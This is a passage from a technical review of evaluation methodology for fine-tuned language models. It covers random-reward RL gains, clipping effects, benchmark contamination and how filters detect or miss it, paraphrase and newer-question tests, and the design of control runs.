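*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same group, reports that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless placeholder text raised its score by 19.4 points without any training. That is within two points of the gain from random rewards, which suggests that the model may need to learn very little during training to improve. It is therefore a poor choice for measuring what models learn from reinforcement learning.

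### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

A habit can only become more common if the updates make it more likely, and it isn't obvious why random rewards would do that. A strong model's answers are mostly right, so most of the rewarded answers are right too, but Shao and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the gains. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so answers without a reward are pushed down, and most of those are right as well. Over many random rewards, the push on every answer averages to zero.

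They argue that clipping upsets this balance. With a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. They think this lets training strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

Decreases are limited proportionally too, so the example does not show which way the effect goes. A two-armed bandit, a toy problem with two options and a reward after each choice, makes the direction clearer. Oertell and colleagues (2025) used one in this dispute. Suppose a program chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a coin flip sets every reward. With a 20% limit, clipping affects B once its probability leaves the range from 8% to 12%. Above 12%, clipping cancels the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 8%, it does the reverse.

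Both effects push B back towards 10%, but not equally hard. In a standard program of this kind, the strength of a push is proportional to the product of the probabilities of A and B. That product is 0.128 if B has risen to 15%, and 0.048 if B has fallen to 5%. Clipping therefore pushes B down from 15% almost three times as hard as it pushes B up from 5%. On balance this favours A, even though A is no better than B. The example involves no reasoning, so a drift of this kind would come from the algorithm.

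Shao and colleagues tested their account by removing clipping in three ways. Random rewards raised both the score and the use of code when clipping was on, but none of the runs without clipping improved reliably over 650 steps. When the researchers repeated the unclipped training with other seeds, however, some runs improved and others got worse.

Chance could produce that pattern. Random updates might move the share of answers with code up and down from 65%, with an average change of zero, until it reaches 0% or 100%. The average share across many runs would then stay at 65%, so 65% of runs would end with code in every answer and 35% with none. At the accuracies above, the first group would gain 11.5 points and the second would lose about 21, which averages to zero across all runs. A researcher who trained only once would still have a 65% chance of seeing a gain.

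Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping supplies a useful signal. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping can change an update. The limit gets smaller as the training step shrinks and as a smaller share of tokens reaches the clipping threshold, and they conclude that the effect is too small to improve performance directly. In their analysis, clipping reduces entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. This makes the model more consistent, which helps only where its most likely answer is right. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives an effect on entropy under random rewards, but finds that the direction depends on the type of clipping. Limiting increases in a token's probability lowers entropy, while limiting decreases raises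 it.

Experiments on another model family show that large gains can occur without clipping. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards on arithmetic word problems. In one set of 55 runs, no training step contained a token outside the clipping range. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four answers still gained more than 10 points. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight did, but a larger exploratory study found almost no difference between the two group sizes. Clipping may still explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more dependably with it than without it.

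Oertell and colleagues doubt that the gains are real. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's group attributes the reported improvements to shortcuts in the algorithms and faulty evaluation, and found in its own experiments that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

### Had the model memorised the benchmark?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining. They tested this by giving models only the beginning of each problem and letting them continue. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers *n* greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the text, which does not include 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word and solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a question about divisors instead.

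The researchers then counted how often each model completed a problem exactly from its first 60%:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

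Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama completed 17.8% of the problems exactly, probably because the last few words are often easy to guess. The last 40% is much harder to guess, and models rarely complete it exactly on recent benchmarks they haven't seen before. Qwen's results when given only the first 60% are therefore strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its training data.

Random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly recite, and small gains on AIME 2025, which it could not. This difference does not show that random rewards worked by bringing back memorised answers. AIME 2025 was also harder for this model in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, so the model may have had less ability there for training to draw out. A benchmark that the model can partly solve but can't recite, as Minerva Math may be, would be a better test.

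To test this directly, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations (the answer to one five-step expression is 8586.00036544592). Nobody could have published these questions in advance. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps rose, as expected if the model was calculating rather than remembering answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the new questions. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

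Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. Contamination is a plausible explanation for the gains on MATH-500, but ruling out mathematical strength goes too far. RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also has no word problems or theorems to recall, and it requires long decimals as answers. Random rewards may have failed there because the habits that help on MATH-500 don't help with this kind of calculation. The experiment does show that random rewards can't generally replace correct ones.

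Their other evidence also has more than one possible explanation. The model's answers changed less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. But a model that already solves many of the questions would also be likely to change fewer answers. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it had before training without the chat template, which suggests that format explains that part of the gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network.

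### Strength, and fit between model and task

If contamination fully explained the gains, uncontaminated models should not improve. Chen and colleagues trained models from the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and report gains from random rewards in all three. Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had found little or no gain in Llama. The results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues included models distilled from stronger ones. They also tested mainly on MATH-500.

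One proposed explanation is that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because they reinforce fewer mistakes. If a model writes eight answers to a question and six are right, rewarding each answer by coin flip reinforces one wrong answer on average. If only two are right, it reinforces three wrong answers on average.

This explains why random rewards damage some models less than others better than it explains why any model improves. For the model with six right answers, an average of three also go unrewarded, and GRPO makes those less likely. In both cases, four answers get the wrong reward on average. Something else must still make the random updates improve the model, such as a habit that is easy to strengthen or a most common answer that is usually right.

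Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point instead to the fit between the model and the task. On this view, weak or misleading rewards can help if the model already has the ability the benchmark tests, and fail if it does not, regardless of the model's general strength. The same model can therefore improve on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation. This explanation is consistent with nearly all the results above, but partly because it is broad. Memorised questions also improve the fit between a model and a benchmark, so a good fit does not rule out contamination.

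*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. An experiment that changes one of these at a time would be more informative.

### Fresh problems and two checkpoints of one model

Mao and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by using one model at many stages of its training. The developers of OLMo-2 7B have released checkpoints from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 school-level word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. At each checkpoint, they trained four copies of the model with correct rewards and eight with random ones. Three of the 37 checkpoints show the range:

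| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best score, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised their answers. But it had probably practised similar ones, because mid-training included synthetic school mathematics and the GSM8K training questions. Task familiarity therefore remains a possible cause.

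The large gains were also rare. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, 15 of the 96 random-reward runs ended with a score of at least 50%, while none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints did. Another 20 of the 96 reached 50% during training but ended below it. The average gain was 3.7 points, and 55 runs ended below the model's starting score. These results agree better with Wu and colleagues' than the best runs suggest, because random rewards brought no reliable improvement in either study. Mao and colleagues did enough repeat runs to see an occasional large gain.

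Those successes depended on a tolerant grader. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or more scored below 50% under a strict rule that required the final answer on its own marked line, and 11 scored zero. Most of the models did not follow the requested format, so they had not gained by learning it. They may still have gained by writing answers that the tolerant grader could parse more easily.

A higher starting score did not predict a larger gain from random rewards in mid-training. The two lowest-scoring checkpoints, at 11.5% and 13.5%, had the largest mean gains, 20.4 and 26.8 points. This counts against a simple version of the strength account, with two caveats. The averages are rough because each checkpoint had only eight runs, and Chen and colleagues' argument is about sampled answers, whereas this test scored the single most likely answer.

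To test the strength account more directly, Mao and colleagues separated the model that writes the training answers from the model that learns from them. They took the last checkpoint of pretraining and the first checkpoint of mid-training, and had each write four answers to each of 500 questions. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with the same coin-flip rewards and no clipping, and repeated this 16 times. Any difference between two models trained on the same set can't come from answer quality or from luck in the rewards.

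| Answers from | Model trained | Score before | Best score after | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. With its own answers, it gained more in 11 of 16 pairs. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, it gained more in only six of 16 pairs and less in nine. Almost all of its average gain from those answers came from the run that reached 80%, and without that run the average would be 0.4 points. Mao and colleagues had planned six significance tests, and only one was significant after correction. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, with the earlier checkpoint's answers,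 but not that the score rose more.

The grader again complicates the comparison, because the earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then generated another, and the grader could take a number from the generated one. When the researchers cut the text off before the new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the later one's barely changed, at 14.5%. With this cutoff, training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average score to 28.8% with its own answers and 21.2% with the other set. The later checkpoint's average score rose to 38.4% and 39.3%, respectively.

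The two models responded differently to the same training, but the one with the higher starting score got worse, which is hard to explain by strength alone. This also changes how to interpret the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining, much of which may have come from learning to stop after the answer.

### Training on nonsense

Mao and colleagues also removed the mathematics from the training questions by replacing each question with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other was entirely random. For each version, they trained 32 copies of the last mid-training checkpoint, which had scored 20.5%, with random rewards and tested them on real problems.

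The best copy with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no copy without it scored above 23% at any test. Neither version's training questions contained mathematics, so the gain can't have come from practice on real problems. The instruction probably led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, and training on such text with random rewards can change how the model answers real questions.

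Although the best run improved, the mean score with the instruction fell to 17.5%. Four copies gained more than 10 points, but eight ended at 5% or lower. Without the instruction, the mean stayed at 20.4%. The difference between four large gains and none is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.125). The evidence is much clearer that the instruction made the model's mathematical performance easier to change in either direction, because 16 of the 32 copies trained with it moved by more than 10 points and none of the others did.

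The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the instruction, because the fully random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve", while the other prompts did not. The general Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. With the instruction, four of eight copies gained more than 10 points, while no copy trained on fully random prompts changed by that much. The best copy with the instruction rose from about 44% to 91.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, one copy with the instruction reached 64%, but the average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

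Real questions from another subject had an effect too. When Mao and colleagues kept the mathematics instruction but used MMLU questions without numbers, one of 16 copies reached 86.5%. If they had rewarded correct answers to those questions, a researcher might have taken that run as evidence that training on general knowledge transfers to mathematics.

### What a random-reward run controls for

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers include spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. A random-reward run uses the same starting model, training questions, algorithm and number of steps as the correct-reward run, but its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Subtracting its score from the correct-reward run's score estimates how much that information added. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference is 7.7 points,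 and it does not depend on the choice of baseline.

The difference still includes some format learning, because correct rewards go only to readable answers, while random rewards go to readable and unreadable answers at the same rate. A run with format rewards controls for this better.

Random rewards can also do harm, so they are an imperfect stand-in for no information. At the last OLMo-2 mid-training checkpoint, correct rewards raised the score by 78.9 points and random rewards lowered it by 6.7. The 85.6-point difference between them overstates the gain from correct rewards, so the comparison also needs the untouched base model.

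When a model improves with both correct and random rewards, the shared part of the gain did not require correct rewards. The random-reward control can't show whether that part came from more use of code, more recall of memorised questions, more readable answers or greater consistency, since all of these can increase without information about the right answers. Correct rewards can still teach a model something on other tasks. They clearly beat random ones on AIME 2025, on RandomCalculation and in every comparison of averages in the OLMo-2 checkpoint table.

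Random-reward and correct-reward runs also have to match in their other settings. In Mao and colleagues' main experiment, the random-reward runs had a term in the training objective that the correct-reward runs lacked.

One random-reward run is seldom enough to estimate the average effect. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, the eight final scores ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. If that figure is typical, a researcher would need about 44 runs to reduce the standard error of the mean to 5 points. Reporting the best run instead lets the answer key influence the result again, because someone has to grade all the runs to find the best one. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs can add at most three bits of information about the right answers, but even one bit is enough to choose a run that scored 77.5% over one that scored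 2.5%.

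## Had the model already seen the test questions or their equivalents?

A fine-tuned model may score higher because it memorized the test questions, or close equivalents, during training. If they are in the fine-tuning data, researchers can search for them, remove them and train again. If they were in the pretraining data, the base model may have memorized them but made little use of them, and fine-tuning on clean data may then make it use them more. Leakage in pretraining is easy to mistake for transfer, because the score rises even though the fine-tuning data contains nothing from the test.

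### Leakage before and during fine-tuning

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, deliberately exposed models to test questions. They gave four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. One copy of each model got clean text, and the other got the same kind of text with five copies of the test sets for GSM8K and MBPP (short Python exercises) near the start. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell back until they roughly matched those of the clean models. After both copies went through the same clean fine-tuning, by SFT or GRPO, the contaminated models were ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison. Someone comparing only the contaminated models' scores before and after fine-tuning would have credited those points to the fine-tuning data.

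Testing on a related benchmark reveals contamination only some of the time. After SFT, the contaminated models led only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller lead on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, and on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. A gain on a clean benchmark can therefore still come from leaked questions. Each lead is weak evidence by itself, because the difference between two independent scores near 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the researchers did not measure variation between training seeds. The repeated pattern across models is stronger evidence.

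Fine-tuning can also make a model forget test solutions it memorised in pretraining. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on MATH's training questions. With fewer than 10 copies in pretraining, fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of the test solutions. With more than 10, it worsened them, because the models lost more by forgetting memorised solutions than they gained by learning to solve new problems. Longer pretraining can have a similar effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that models can forget questions they saw 144 times if training continues past five times the compute-optimal amount of text, although *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a significant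 effect of contamination after that much training.

Some recent base models can recite benchmark questions from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other test questions with their answers, covering 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. Counting every recited question as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. The adjusted score is probably too low, since the model could presumably have solved some of the recited questions anyway. None of the four models wrote out a complete MATH-500 item, but this is weaker evidence that they hadn't seen the benchmark, because the partial-prompt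 test that exposed Qwen2.5 gives a model more help and might still find memorization.

The clearest recent case of leakage in fine-tuning data is described in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026). The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The researchers think the copies probably caused the rise, but the model also trained on other data at that stage, so measuring the copies' contribution would require a run without them.

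### How filters look for copies

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram filter searches the training data for n-grams that also appear in a benchmark and removes any document with enough matches. A substring filter does the same with runs of characters.

Developers disagree about how much overlap with test data justifies removing training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes removing any document that contains a run of eight tokens from any of 208 benchmarks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops a training example that contains at least half of them. The filter in *Infini-gram* (2024) removes a document only if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the test data, so it would miss a single test question inside a long web page. A filter that is too strict removes harmless text, so the one in the *Phi-4 Technical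 Report* (2024) tries to ignore 13-grams that are common in ordinary text.

A 13-gram filter looks for unbroken runs of 13 words, so changing one word in every 13 defeats it. Short questions can escape it unchanged. One MBPP exercise, "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", has only ten words, too few to contain a 13-gram. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same exercise in Olmo 3's training data, but the longest run of words its description shared with the test item was "write a function".

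Searching by meaning catches more of these cases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then checks whether the closest matches are the same question. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) introduced this kind of filter. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar one, used to check the models' post-training data against 30 benchmarks.

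Instead of filtering the training data, researchers can remove overlapping problems from the test. *Concise-9B* (2026) excluded 465 test problems that overlapped with its training problems. Most were MATH test problems that nearly duplicate MATH training problems, or MMLU-Pro questions that come from MMLU's test set, so even an official split between training and test questions can leak. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) recalculated its gain on a benchmark of questions about charts after removing overlapping questions. The gain was 6.51 points without the one question that the filter had flagged, and 6.46 without the two questions whose charts overlapped with training charts.

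### Duplicates that share no wording

A semantic duplicate is a training item worded differently from a test item but sufficient to teach its solution. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for them in the data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish everything they train on:

1. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.
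2. For each test problem, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each match set the same task, set a more general one, or supplied the insight that the test problem needed.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed many duplicates.

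The study calls its figures lower bounds, because it covered so little of the pretraining text and because the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one. But the figures could also be too high, because a single false match is enough to mark a test problem as contaminated. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. The second judge should have removed many of these false matches, and about 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, so duplication of MBPP is certainly common. Still, the 76% for CodeForces is more informative than the 100% for MBPP, because the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the check.

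The researchers then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substring (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates may understate how well the filters work. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, so most of the duplicates used to test the filters were ones that the earlier filtering had missed. The same methods would probably remove a larger share of duplicates from unfiltered data.

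### Training on half of a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a score. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen half), and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related control benchmark. Memorisation should help only on the seen half, while a skill should help on both halves and the control. The researchers call a gain that reaches the unseen half but not the control "shallow generalization".

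One benchmark was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logic trees. The researchers made duplicates by having a model write new stories from the same trees. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training because Olmo 3 Instruct is not a reasoning model.

| Benchmark and training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
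| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten exercises and solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, while the control stayed flat. The model therefore gained almost nothing from having seen particular questions. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery from 125 worked examples, which is closer to task familiarity than to remembering the test.

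Training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR changed the score by less than 3 points, which rules out a shared topic as the cause. The experiment couldn't test whether practice with the form of the mystery raises the score, because the researchers found nothing like a MuSR problem in Olmo's post-training data. Training on fresh mysteries with unrelated logic trees would test that.

Some of the gain may also have come from learning the teacher's way of reasoning. The fine-tuned models scored 86% to 87% when Opus wrote the worked solutions, but about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

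The researchers acknowledge that the controls are the weakest part of the design. MuSR's control was True Detective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where guessing would give about 24%, and a model scoring that close to chance may improve without any visible change in its score. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, is a set of science questions, and there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those. About half of ZebraLogic was also in the model's earlier training data, so many of its "unseen" puzzles were not new.

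HumanEval was a much better control for MBPP, and it gave the opposite result. After training on semantic duplicates, HumanEval rose by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point rise on the unseen half of MBPP, so the gain was not shallow in this case. Neither rise is very certain, though, because they are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors respectively if the scores are treated as independent.

### Duplicates at a natural rate

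Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than a set made only of them. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, so the researchers estimated that each test problem has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes over the data, the scores were:

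| Model | Unseen half, before | Unseen half, clean data | Unseen half, with duplicates | Lead over clean data, unseen half | Lead over clean data, seen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 | 15.3 |

The lead on mysteries with no duplicate was between two-thirds and three-quarters as large as the lead on the duplicated mysteries. All three leads on the unseen half are statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation between questions, not between training seeds. Olmo had no lead after five passes, and part of its later lead came from a drop in the clean run's score. An earlier summary of the study, *soft contamination*, put the gain on unseen questions at 13 to 19 points.

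The rate occurs naturally for MBPP's simple exercises, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Each MuSR mystery has two suspects, so guessing scores 50%, and the base models started at or just above that. The experiment therefore shows how much a little practice can teach a model that can barely do the task. A model that had already practised might gain less.

### Where a duplicate ends and practice begins

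One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The study matched it with a training item on finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list. Kadane's algorithm, a standard method, solves the list problem directly and solves the string problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. A student who noticed this would get credit for understanding the method.

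When the researchers classified a sample of the duplicates, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements but could be solved by the same algorithm. Only 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim. If contamination includes any training item that is enough to teach the solution to a test item, it also includes a good textbook on the test's subject.

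Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify leaked items by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If so, the item leaked, even if someone reworded or translated it. The largest-sum problem would be in the training data whether or not MBPP existed, so by this test it is not a leaked test item. Angulo and colleagues put new questions that follow a pattern the model has practised heavily in a separate category. How to treat these depends on which ability the score is supposed to measure.

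If the fine-tuning data contains many problems that teach a benchmark's solutions, the model has in effect trained for that benchmark, and a higher score on it is weak evidence of transfer from another domain, even if the exposure was fair. The model may still have learned something useful. After finding such problems in the data, we could still claim that the model can write short programs, but not that training on history essays taught it to program.

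### Altered questions

Researchers who can't search the training data can change the test. A model that memorised the original wording should do worse on a paraphrase, but the paraphrase may also be harder for clean models, which never saw the questions. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, because rewording had made the wrong endings harder to reject. They corrected for this by subtracting a clean model's drop.

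The same correction works for a fine-tuned model and its base:

wording-dependent gain = gain on original questions − gain on paraphrased questions

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 50% to 62% on the original questions and from 45% to 52% on the paraphrases. The gains are 12 and 7 points, so 5 points of the gain on the originals depend on their wording. Any extra difficulty in the paraphrases largely cancels out, because it affects the model's scores both before and after fine-tuning.

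The other 7 points could still come from exposure to the test questions or their equivalents. Xiao and Cheng analysed Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Models trained on the original questions scored an average of 18.7 points higher on those questions than on paraphrases, after correction. Models trained on the paraphrases showed no such gap, so this comparison did not detect them, but testing them on newly written questions of the same kind did.

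*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that leaked knowledge can raise scores even after the underlying structure of the test questions has changed. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, in which the right option depended on an arbitrary private fact that a model could not work out by reasoning. Singh trained one adapter on the facts for half of the tasks and a second adapter on the facts for the other half, so every task had one exposed and one unexposed model. The unexposed models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. It added nearly as much on paraphrased tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed underlying structure.

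Schaeffer and colleagues saw the opposite. Gains from memorisation vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Because their models were so small, the models solved almost no MATH problems without memorisation and had no other ability to connect the leaked solutions to.

Altered tasks can be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that changing the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without a model known not to have seen the original tasks, nobody can say how much of each drop came from harder tasks. A separate check on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, provides more direct evidence of leakage. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of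 63 for its predecessor.

Generated tests can go further and change the rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on altered arithmetic, so a memorised answer is usually wrong. But models often still used standard arithmetic, even after many examples of the new rules. Such a test therefore also measures how well a model can avoid applying the usual rules, and fine-tuning could improve that without improving its mathematics.

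### Questions newer than the model

The base model can't have memorised questions written after its training ended. For a fine-tuned model, the relevant date is the later of the pretraining and fine-tuning data cutoffs, since the fine-tuning data may be newer.

New questions may also be harder or easier than old ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that three models scored higher on competition problems from before their cutoffs than on later ones. The pattern held for all three on the International Mathematical Olympiad but was mixed or reversed on some other competitions, which suggests that difficulty also changed from year to year.

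The same problem affects Oat-Zero's gain on AIME'24, almost none of which appeared on AIME'25. Leakage of the older exam or the greater difficulty of the newer one could explain the difference.

Grouping questions by difficulty reduces this problem but leaves fewer questions in each group. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published research findings, shows no consistent advantage for older tasks within each difficulty level. With GPT-5, scores on easy tasks were 61.8 before the cutoff and 61.6 after it, while scores on hard tasks were 18.2 and 22.5. Most scores have error ranges of 9 to 23 points, so the comparison could miss a large effect.

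A steady supply of new questions helps more. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, which draws questions from new mathematics papers every month and retires each set after three months. Each set takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Models have almost always scored about the same on sets from before and after the models' release, which suggests little leakage. But the researchers made the questions harder in August 2026 to keep up with better models, so a drop in scores at that point would not be evidence of leakage.

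Even a new question can follow an old template, and its answer may already be online. An agent with web access could find that answer during the test, so fine-tuning that improved its searching would raise its score. For this reason, MathArena gives models Python and other local tools but no internet connection.

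## Which control runs show what in the training caused the gain?

To find out which part of the training caused a gain, researchers have to train another model. This control run repeats the original training with one suspected cause removed or replaced.

It is hard to remove only one thing. Deleting a third of the training examples also shortens the training by a third, unless the researcher fills the gap with neutral examples or more passes over the rest. Each common design therefore leaves some candidate causes in place:

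| Control run | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Same format with empty or shuffled content | Subject matter and reasoning | Answer format, amount of training |
| Wrong final answers | Correct final answers | Correct intermediate steps, writing style, format |
| Matched answer length | Differences in length | Format, style and skill |
| One subset of the data left out | What only that subset teaches | Whatever the remaining data also teaches |
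| Varied prompts | Reliance on one fixed wording | The trained skill and answer format |
| Same training from an earlier checkpoint | Abilities that only the later checkpoint had | Everything the training itself supplies |

Random rewards are a control of the same kind, as are training texts that resemble a benchmark without duplicating it.

### Dividing a gain between two causes

When two ingredients could explain a gain, a researcher can train all four combinations of them. Suppose a set of training data teaches both an answer format and a skill, and the four runs score as follows:

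| | Without skill content | With skill content |
|---|---|---|
| Without the format | 40 | 44 |
| With the format | 46 | 52 |

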